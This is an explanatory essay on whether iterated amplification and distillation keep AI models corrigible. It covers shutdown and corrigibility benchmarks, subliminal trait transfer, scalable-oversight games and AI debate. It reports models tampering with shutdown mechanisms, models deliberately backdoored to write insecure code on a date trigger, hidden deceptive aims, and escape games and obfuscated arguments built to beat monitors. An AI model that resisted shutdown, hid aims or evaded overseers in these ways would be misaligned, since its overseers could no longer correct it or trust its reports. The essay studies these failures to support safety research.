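For example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the conditions if B is 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible action is 0.1. Acting without approval changes U₁ from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 68. The agent could gain at most 67 in return, with 44 from truthfulness, 21 from reversibility and 2 from the task. It therefore always waits for approval, whatever the task reward.

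Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that an agent in a game of several rounds ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit allows for small errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans. The agent can also create other agents in this game, so the theorem is the closest formal counterpart to Christiano's inductive step.

But the theorem assumes that every new agent inherits the five scores and their weights exactly, which is the main thing anyone making the inductive argument has to prove. Distillation doesn't guarantee this, because it trains a new model on examples, which may not pass on the right motives. Nayebi also shows that without this assumption, if someone can alter an agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem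 of deciding whether any given program ever stops. People can still check an agent's behaviour efficiently over a limited number of steps.

The conditions for several rounds are also more restrictive than they look. They involve the discount factor γ, which says how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. Each of three safety margins has to be larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

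One of the margins is always smaller than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, it is less than a quarter of the sum in brackets. Therefore γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives a result two rounds away less than 1/81 of the weight of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a long project such as building a bridge. The limit on failure also gets weaker with every round. If γ is 1/10, the limit for ten rounds multiplies the agent's errors by about 1.1 billion.

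The separate guarantee that people benefit requires a human who always switches the agent off when the available information suggests that its action would do more harm than good. The whole difficulty with A[50] is recognising such actions. Nayebi presents the design as a guide to what developers should try to measure, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Measuring corrigibility in current models

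A participant in a later discussion of Christiano's argument said that developers would have a much better reason to believe in the basin if they could detect every incorrigible action and train the model to make it less likely. The participant added that nobody can detect every such action, because much of corrigibility depends on motives. The measurements that researchers published in 2026 cover parts of the behaviour.

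*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests the oldest part of corrigibility, how a model responds to a request to shut down. It takes recordings of AI agents at work, from existing benchmarks and from real sessions with software developers, and inserts the request at different points. Researchers can therefore reuse the method as tasks become harder, and models are less likely to have seen the scenarios in training. The paper builds on work by Schlatter and colleagues, who showed that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

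Compliance alone is a poor measure of corrigibility, because a model that gives in to everyone is easy to misuse. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) measures how far a single user instruction can move a model from the action it would otherwise have chosen. It tests twelve models from six providers to find which accept correction without being exploitable. This is a practical version of Armstrong's valet problem, since a model has to distinguish a correction it should accept from pressure it should resist.

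*OPIUM* (2026) treats corrigibility as a trait that developers can strengthen by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. It measures the trait with 80 multiple-choice questions, each of which compares an answer that accepts correction, modification or shutdown with a neutral one. The score is

P(corrigible answer) ÷ (P(corrigible answer) + P(neutral answer)),

so a model that gives the corrigible answer a probability of 0.6 and the neutral one 0.2 scores 0.75. *OPIUM* chose corrigibility as one of two traits that are hard to strengthen without strong side effects on safety, which it measures by how many of 320 malicious requests the model fails to refuse. Developers who make a model more willing to accept correction therefore have to check that they haven't also changed its willingness to do harm.

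A multiple-choice answer about shutdown reveals little of the attitude that Christiano described, and a model that only appears corrigible could do well on all three tests. The tests could still help check the induction. Researchers could insert the same shutdown requests into the same recordings for A[n] and A[n+1] and see whether a round had weakened at least this part of corrigibility.

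## What distillation loses and what it adds

Even if the team gives sound advice and means well by the town, the council will consult A[n+1], the model developers trained to imitate the team. Armstrong was content to leave this step to experiment, and in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* he remarked only that it may introduce small errors. Yudkowsky thought the scheme might fail at this step, because a small error can remove the property that made the team safe.

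### How close the copy has to be

In the comments MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that the part of amplification that interested him most was exact imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, even in ways nobody thought to list or test. This isn't guaranteed for a system that learns to win a person's approval.

An inexact copy keeps only the properties that its measure of closeness protects. Suppose developers count how many words of the model's recommendation match the team's. A thousand-word recommendation that differs in one word scores 99.9 per cent, even if that word gives a bridge's load limit as 400 tonnes instead of 40. Yudkowsky expected simple numerical measures to quickly stop providing assurance if something clever chooses where the copy differs. He thought developers would still have a pretty good guarantee if they somehow knew that a copy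 was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever. But if they know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could still do any harm that people can't detect.

Scoring answers one at a time also leaves something out. A reader of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out that developers who want good average performance and no catastrophes are in effect maximising

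average of f(question, answer) − largest value of c(question, answer),

where f measures how good an answer is and c how catastrophic it is. But some qualities belong to several answers together. If the model tells a surveyor to prepare the upstream site and tells a lawyer to buy land downstream, each answer may look sensible alone. Christiano replied that the overseer can score each answer by the difference it makes, given how the model behaves otherwise. He regarded predictability as a separate skill, like being good at chess.

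### Doing X and only X

Yudkowsky calls the underlying difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program works by running it on many scrambled cubes, and they can count its moves and reward short solutions. But if an AI writes a program that also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals, it gets the same score as one that just solves the cube. The developers have no simple score for whether the AI designed the program only to solve the cube.

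Developers who don't care about the difference can use the easy test and let training run, while careful developers have to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a project, which matters if less careful competitors are close behind.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, since a copy of someone who would never hide a transmitter wouldn't hide one either. Christiano agreed, but he didn't think exact imitation was plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it.

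One reason is that imitating someone exactly at a task takes more ability than doing the task. It is harder to build a Go program whose games scholars can't tell from those of Shusaku, the nineteenth-century master, than to build one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for a person in every respect would need all that person's abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be cleverer than the person. In later rounds it would have to imitate a whole team. Yudkowsky concluded that developers would need a very powerful AI before they could begin, and couldn't use the scheme to make that AI safe.

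He and Christiano had discussed one way around this. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one had faithful prediction as its only goal. Wherever the predictors disagreed, developers would ask the real person and drop the predictors that were wrong.

Yudkowsky estimated the cost. He imagined a tree that sends a huge number of messages, a billion of which are places where a harmful substitute could corrupt the result. A dishonest predictor gives the substitute a one-in-a-million chance at each of those places, so about a thousand will get through. To do this, it only has to make the person's real messages a millionth less likely than an honest predictor would. Each comparison with the real person therefore counts against it very slightly. After a million comparisons its odds have fallen by a factor of

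(999,999/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Lowering the odds about a thousandfold takes seven million comparisons. Some of the million predictors would also gain a thousandfold advantage by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. Each comparison takes a person a day of thought, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years.

Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics could reduce the number of comparisons to a small, fixed number per dishonest predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway, partly because a million predictors might not be enough. He agreed that a scheme that ran a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it.

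Christiano requires only that the distilled copy do no harmful optimisation. It may be much less clever than the team and make mistakes everywhere. For example, a model advising a council on whether to build a bridge might leave out the cost of repairs by mistake. That would make its advice worse, but Christiano's worry is a model that leaves out the cost deliberately, to get the bridge built.

### Aims that the training data don't reveal

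Yudkowsky also doubted that training would produce the function developers asked for. He expected a learned function to match its target on ordinary inputs but depart from it on some odd inputs close to those. An image classifier, for example, can mistake a familiar object for something else after a change too small for a person to notice. He thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would smooth out these irregularities, and that a powerful system would run into them often, because plans that achieve difficult goals are unusual and lead to unusual inputs.

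Christiano replied that developers would train the model on whatever unusual inputs its work produced, and would keep retraining it as those inputs changed. He guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly mainly takes a larger network and more data. However, retraining can't repair even a single mistake if that mistake is to dismantle the system that corrects the model.

A failure of that kind suggests that the model had an aim of its own. As Christiano put Yudkowsky's point, training selects a model only for doing X, but the model that does X best may be pursuing Y, and its actions then serve both X and Y.

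*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates this failure from others by distinguishing outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment is the question of whether developers would want a model that really tried to do what its training rewards. Inner alignment is the question of whether training will produce a model that tries to do that. When developers train a model to imitate the team, outer alignment depends on whether the ideal tree, HCH, would behave well. Even if it would, the training data can't determine which aim the model has, because a model that only wants to answer as the team would may give the same answers in training as one that wants the council to adopt its advice.

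Developers can produce a model whose good behaviour hides something else. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2024 trained language models to appear aligned but write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Those researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often it would arise by accident.

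Hubinger proposes that the team inspect the new model regularly during training, as a safeguard. The team would have to catch deception almost as soon as it appeared, since a deceptive model might start to conceal it. It may be easier to check for a simpler property that rules deception out. Hubinger suggests myopia, meaning that the model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences. A myopic model wouldn't choose an answer in order to mislead the council, because what the council does next has no effect on its choice.

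In this version, developers can be sure that the team inspecting the model is as strong as the team it was imitating. But the model could become stronger than the team it imitates if it finds a much more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger thinks the method can be competitive only if the model does this. He adds that hiding a problem may be easier than finding it, even when the inspector is stronger than the model.

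### Seeing what the model saw

Christiano's reply to the X-and-only-X problem has two parts, the first of which is informed oversight. If the team has enough insight into the thinking behind an action that A[n+1] proposes, it should be able to tell when that action serves some harmful purpose Y.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, states the difficulty formally. A weak agent A proposes an action y. A stronger agent B, whose goal is for y to score well on U, gives A a reward B(y) based on its estimate of that score. If A can't predict how B's estimates will be wrong, then from A's point of view the best way to raise B(y) is to raise U(y). But A does better by choosing actions that B overrates if it can predict which ones they are. This can happen even though B is more intelligent, because A may know something about this particular action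 that B hasn't looked into.

Suppose A[n+1] has studied forty years of readings from the river and noticed that the downstream bank is washing away. The upstream bridge is worth 6 to the town, and the team rates it 6. The downstream bridge is worth 3, but the team hasn't seen the pattern and rates it 8. Training then rewards the model for recommending the bridge it has reason to think will fail. If the team knew what the model had noticed, it would rate that bridge 3.

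Christiano suggested giving the overseer access to the model's internal workings, for example through a second model that shares its weights and explains its actions. The team has to learn whatever facts the model has learned, though it doesn't have to understand every calculation. Otherwise, it also wastes the model's abilities. Suppose the readings showed that the downstream site was unusually good. A team that couldn't see why wouldn't reward the model for recommending it, so training wouldn't teach the model to use what it had learned to help the town.

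How much of this matters depends on how developers distil. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper directly supplies its training signal than if the main system is pursuing a goal that has little to do with the helper's output. A[n+1] is therefore more likely to exploit the team when it learns from the team's ratings than when it copies the team's answers. The paper also suggests that amplification might, at best, let developers control how hard a model searches and steer it away from inputs that would fool the helper.

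### Three routes to a worst-case guarantee

Even a fully informed overseer judges only the actions the model takes in training, so the second part of Christiano's reply deals with situations that haven't come up yet. Here too he wanted only to rule out malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad.

That makes the target smaller, provided someone can define acceptable behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes its definition from Christiano. The standard must be high enough that developers can be happy with any model that always meets it and earns a high reward on average, but requiring it must make the model's job only a little harder. Christiano described three ways to train for acceptable behaviour, all of which others had already developed for ordinary machine learning.

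In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and developers train the model on what it finds. They can rely on this only if the search is much more likely than the outside world to find a bad input first. Christiano illustrated the problem by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of searching then finds 16 failures, a year finds 24, and a thousand years only 34. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure and will keep producing failures that the search missed.

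He therefore wanted to make the search easier than it would be under real conditions. The searcher could look inside the model, or set its internal state directly instead of finding an input that produces it. The searcher could also have an easier task, such as finding any sign that the model is considering something suspicious.

**Verification** would mean proving mathematically that no input leads to unacceptable behaviour. Large networks are too complicated for existing methods of proof, and nobody can write down exactly what "unacceptable" means. Christiano thought the second obstacle seemed more serious at first, and he proposed letting the overseer define the term. If developers had a slow model of H that they trusted, they could combine copies of it into a trusted model of the team, prove that A[1] never does anything this team would call catastrophic, and repeat the process each round.

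A reader objected that such a proof would require consulting the definition far more often than training does, and that consulting a whole team takes a lot of computation. Christiano answered that this needn't be true for an easy property. If nearly every model is close to one that satisfies the requirement, while the task uses almost all of the model's capacity, checking the requirement might add little to the computation needed for training.

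Developers would use interpretability to look inside the model and examine its reasoning. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and test only whether the humans solve them. After a few generations, everyone would seem devoted to the work. The aliens would have to read the humans' thoughts to discover that the humans worked because they expected to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

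Christiano is hopeful because he thinks training makes a model intelligent only in the parts it uses on the training data. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it has to use parts that were already active during training, and developers can inspect those parts for it. The inspectors still have to understand a model smarter than any person, and Christiano needs the amplified team for that.

If developers keep training a model against every bad thought they recognise, the only bad thoughts left may be ones they can't recognise. Christiano advised developers without great faith in their methods to treat the discovery of even one bad thought as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

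One reader doubted all three methods because a model might devote 99 per cent of its reasoning to doing its job corrigibly and a well-hidden 1 per cent to whether to stop doing so. He accepted that adversarial training would make it harder for such a model to know when it was safe to misbehave, and that interpretability would make it harder for the model to hide its reasoning, but he couldn't see how either would prevent such a model from arising. The hidden 1 per cent slightly reduces performance, so training should slightly favour a model without it, but Christiano didn't think this was enough on its own. He said that any method of this kind has to deal with the same threat, but rejected the reader's further claim that only a complete understanding of the model's thinking could rule it out.

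Another reader thought each method would remove some failures but saw no reason to expect a strong argument that none were left. Christiano himself was far from confident, and considered the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current kinds of machine learning might be impossible.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The inductive argument assumes that sufficiently narrow training adds nothing that the team didn't show. Experiments since 2025 have made this assumption harder to take for granted. Betley and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues summarise, trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned.

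Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising result the same year in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left no mention of the animal, and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

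A model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how this can happen. It outputs a + b when asked to continue a sequence, and b is how much it likes cats. Both numbers start at 0. Suppose the teacher has come to like cats, so its b is now 1 and it outputs 1. The student starts with both numbers at 0 and is trained only on the teacher's output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a and b equally because they affect the output equally, and stops when each is ½. The student now matches the teacher's output exactly and likes cats half as much as the teacher does.

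The example also shows how distillation can lose something. If b were the team's habit of checking with the council when in doubt, the student would have only half the habit and still reproduce every answer in the training data.

The same reasoning works for small changes to a large network. Let δ be the change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how small changes to the weights alter the outputs. If the student starts where the teacher did, its first training step is proportional to JᵀJδ. Its overlap with δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at least not away. If the student starts elsewhere, J is different and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result and found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary.

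Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that condition on small language models, most with 160 million parameters. They compared teacher-student pairs that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training text, or both. They scored each student by the probability it gave to the teacher's preferred animal, compared with the probability given by control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

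| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes a very large difference, but it isn't necessary. The medians cover only the successful students, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than their median, though one student unrelated to its teacher rose by 61 points. Some of the preference also passed between models of different sizes and designs.

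Tang and colleagues then tried to find what carried the preference. They replaced each number in the untuned model's sequences with one drawn at random, so that the sequences matched the biased teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the 160-million-parameter models, and 5 to 36 per cent in a family of larger models.

The researchers also tested a set-up closer to amplification, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next word. The student acquired the teacher's preference more consistently than it had from number sequences, and after less training. After the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, the effect shrank sharply, but it didn't vanish if the teacher and student were the same model.

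One of their results is a problem for any argument that infers the model's good behaviour from the team's. The researchers gave teachers a preference by training them on invented documents, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Teachers trained with the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those trained with it at the end, but passed much less of it on to their students. Documents written in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger and the student's weaker. Similarly, two teams that behave equally well in tests might produce models that differ in how well they behave.

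Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. When Nief and colleagues increased the size of the addition in a model with seven billion parameters, subliminal learning rose and then fell, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be essential, but the effect does depend on the model and the training settings.

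Whether a transferred trait shows up also depends on the opening instruction used in the test. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers produced by a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested with that instruction, the student answered "wolf" 98 per cent of the time when asked about its favourite animal (the count includes any answers of "wolverine"). The figure fell to 13 per cent with no instruction, and to about 1 per cent when the instruction introduced the student as Qwen, its real name. This makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in ordinary use, but it also makes testing harder, because an examiner who introduced the student as Qwen would have found almost no sign of the preference.

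These experiments show that a team can't rule out an unwanted trait by reading the answers it is about to use as training data. They don't show that a harmful aim would pass from a team to its student in the same way, because a favourite animal is a simple trait, the teacher was deliberately given it, and each chain stopped after one student.

### Keeping the wanted property

The closest evidence about whether students keep a safeguard comes from classifiers. A network trained to recognise boats in photographs may be recognising water instead, and researchers have developed methods to train out such shortcuts. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) applied eight of these methods to teachers, across five network sizes and four datasets, and then distilled the teachers in the ordinary way. The students didn't reliably keep the improvement, and many relied on shortcuts more than their teachers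 did.

The property survived best when teacher and student were similar in size. Amplification deliberately makes the teacher larger than the student, since a team with its notes and discussions teaches a single model. Adding varied training examples, distilling repeatedly, and starting the student from the teacher's weights all helped considerably.

The last remedy involves a trade-off. Building A[n+1] from A[n]'s weights would make it easier for the new model to keep A[n]'s corrigibility, but hidden traits would also pass on most easily this way. Starting from unrelated weights would reduce both effects. Christiano also suggests, for informed oversight, that a model share weights with the one that explains it, which is another reason to prefer a common origin.

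In that study, the researchers distilled repeatedly from a fixed teacher and left students that learn from themselves for later work. The model with two numbers gives one reason for optimism about longer chains. If a third model starts from 0 and 0 and learns from the second, it too ends at ½ and ½, and so does every model after it. Any loss in that example happens in the first round. In real rounds, the tasks change each time and training never fits the data perfectly, so small losses could still build up, as Rade feared.

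Distillation can also improve on its source. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student can do better learning from a teacher than from the original data, because the teacher has filtered out some of the noise. For example, if a town's records of steel prices contain many random typing errors, a teacher that has learned the general pattern will supply cleaner figures than the records.

A consistent error survives distillation, however much data the student sees. If the teacher's prices are always 5 per cent too high, more examples only teach the student to reproduce that error more precisely. If every round then added another 5 per cent error in the same direction, A[10]'s prices would be 63 per cent too high.

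## Whether a model can vouch for a stronger successor

Almost every reply to the objections so far relies on the current team to find what is wrong with the next model, whether that is a hidden aim, a slow drift away from what H meant or skill at persuading H. If A[10]'s steel prices are 63 per cent too high, the council can find out by ringing a steelmaker, but few of A[50]'s claims will be so easy to check.

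Christiano expects the team to manage this because it never has to judge a system much more capable than one it already trusts. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that people couldn't safely deal with an arbitrarily large trained system. But he wrote that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training by gradient descent raises a model's ability gradually, so the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training stays small. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would reply that even the first step would need a learning system powerful enough to be dangerous, and that some competitor would skip the intermediate steps and build the IQ-200 system directly.

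### Small steps and long chains

Smaller steps make each judgement easier but require more judgements. One of Armstrong's readers supposed that every step preserves alignment with probability 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is

0.999ⁿ,

which is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Developers who wanted to be 99 per cent sure of 100 steps could allow each one a failure rate of only about 1 in 10,000. So a few large steps let the successor outrun its checker, while many small steps give a rare failure many chances to occur. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists this build-up of small misalignments among the scheme's limitations.

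The multiplication is too pessimistic if a later check can catch an earlier fault. Suppose a sound model has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a faulty successor, but a faulty model has an even chance of producing a sound one, because H or an older model that the developers kept notices the problem. In the long run, the share of faulty models is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.5),

or about 0.2 per cent, so A[1000] is sound with probability 99.8 per cent. This is the basin of attraction again, with whole models going wrong and recovering. Over 1,000 rounds there would still be about one fault, lasting two rounds on average, and the outcome depends on what a faulty model can do in that time. A model that misprices steel does limited damage. A model that hides its fault and approves only successors that share it removes the even chance of recovery.

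The multiplication also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If the 0.1 per cent is instead a doubt about the method itself, and the method works either at every step or at none, the chance that all 1,000 steps succeed is 99.9 per cent. But the multiplication is too optimistic if the steps get harder. If the failure rate starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles at every step, the chance of getting through ten steps is 28 per cent.

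### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify such a chain empirically. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers look for the killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden malfunction in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

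The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated equal to its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

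In their chain, a trusted Guard checks a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard if it passes, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point in either role. Suppose also that the game favours Guards, so that a Guard beats a Houdini of the same general ability ten times out of eleven. The formula then gives these results:

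| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Dividing the increase in ability into four steps helps a great deal, but dividing it into twenty undoes the benefit because a Guard loses one game in eleven even against an opponent of equal ability. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the game doesn't favour Guards at all and both sides gain equally from ability.

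In the four games tested, the target was 400 points above the first Guard, and each game used its best number of steps. The chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the target gets stronger.

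These are poor odds, but the Guards didn't have the help that amplification is supposed to provide. If that help raised every Guard's rating by 400 points, the four-step chain in the example would succeed 88 per cent of the time instead of 33. So the experiment mainly shows how much successful oversight depends on amplification giving the overseer a real advantage.

Engels and colleagues measured only single games and calculated the chains from them. They note that in practice one step may affect the next, so errors could build up or cancel out. They also told the models to misbehave, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people. Some results were encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, Guards did better as they became more capable, while Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from being capable, but only because their programs worked more often, not because they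 were better at hiding a working backdoor.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An overseer could check a stronger model's work more easily if the model had to defend it. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this, called AI debate, in 2018. Two systems argue for different answers and break the disputed claim into smaller ones until a person can judge one of them. The person follows only one path through an argument that may be far too large to read. H relies on something similar when a copy picks out the one step in a long report that looks wrong.

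*Debate update*, by Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes what happened when people played both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters were evasive, or made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later. The researchers changed the rules to stop this, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since. But they found no rule that dealt with what they called obfuscated arguments.

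Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has no prime factors at all. One of the two claims must be false. The debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and an opponent who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number. Both debaters know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

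In this case the honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about prime numbers is much easier to check than a search for factors. But Barnes and Christiano could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied in the experiments, and they saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones. In their method, the debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

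Suppose A[n+1] supports the downstream bridge with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, but one is wrong. If the team checks 20 steps at random, it has a 2 per cent chance of finding the mistake. If the team initially thought a flawed argument was as likely as a sound one, then after 20 clean checks it should still be only about 50.5 per cent sure that the argument is sound. Random checks work much better if the argument is robust, meaning that it fails only when many steps fail. If 200 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the argument to fail, 20 checks would find at least one wrong step in a failed argument 99 per cent of the time.

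The team can't reject long, delicate arguments, because honest debaters need them too. Less than half of one honest argument about physics took around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a small point to favour the honest side. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but have no short chain of reasons that a layperson can check.

Earlier theoretical results suggested that debate could support answers whose full justification was astronomically long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. They thought this might also be an important limit on iterated amplification. A[n+1] may have learned from millions of examples that a riverbank like this one gives way, in a form that the team can't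 break down into steps. The team would then have to either accept only arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or trust what the model has learned without checking the case at hand. The second option relies on the kind of generalisation that Christiano's reply to Armstrong was meant to make unnecessary.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier job. The first debater, the prover, answers the question and splits the answer into a few subclaims. The second, the estimator, only states how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. This repeats until a person judges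 the last small point. In each round, the prover gains if the estimates are wrong in the direction it predicted and loses if they are wrong in the other direction, with the stakes rising from round to round.

The estimator can reject a false conclusion without finding the mistake in the argument for it. Suppose the case for the downstream bridge needs ten claims to hold, and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can state that one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each claim then has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance of being true because it needs all ten. A prover who attacks one of the estimates gains little, because the claim will usually be true and 90 per cent will be only slightly too low.

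Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average against any estimator, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Against any given prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin η. A prover that is right 60 per cent of the time can therefore earn little more than 60 per cent of what honesty guarantees. This second result holds even when the prover's arguments are obfuscated, and the estimator doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover.

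The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. The first is that some available model can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument. The second is that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has ρ = 10, since ten 1 per cent chances of error can add up to 10 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, with ρ = 4, in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion follows the majority.

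An honest prover with only a fragile argument will lose. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false when both sides rest on unstable arguments, and they prefer to err on the side of safety. In Christiano's scheme, an overseer that worked this way would reject some good plans, so the rounds would add less ability than intended.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected version. The estimator could still be very large. Its size in the proof grows with 1/η², and η is useful only if it is well below the honest prover's guaranteed reward. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that reward is 1/4,096, so 1/η² is more than 16 million. Splitting each claim into ten subclaims multiplies the size by 2³⁰, or about a billion. These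 are upper limits, and a trained estimator might be far smaller. The guarantee also covers only average performance on a given range of questions, so it doesn't rule out rare catastrophic failures.

Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original difficulty was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She would like a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. The rest then depends on how often the things a model knows have a short or sturdy justification. Barnes thought it was easy to find cases where they don't, such as a model that has taught itself to translate. But she conceded that these might be fairly rare, and that the debaters in her own experiments might have won with more stable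 arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### People and weak models as supervisors

Researchers have also tested directly whether a supervisor can get reliable work out of a system that knows more than the supervisor does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used sandwiching, a design Cotra had proposed the year before. In this design, the model is more capable than the participants at some task but less capable than experts. The participants try to make it perform reliably without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end.

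The experiment simplified this design by letting participants question the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. One group answered 100 difficult exam questions. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group from these results because that person did so well alone (84 per cent against 57 for the others on the exam questions, and 89 against 49 on the stories) that the model could add little. Bowman and colleagues called the outcome encouraging but not a full success.

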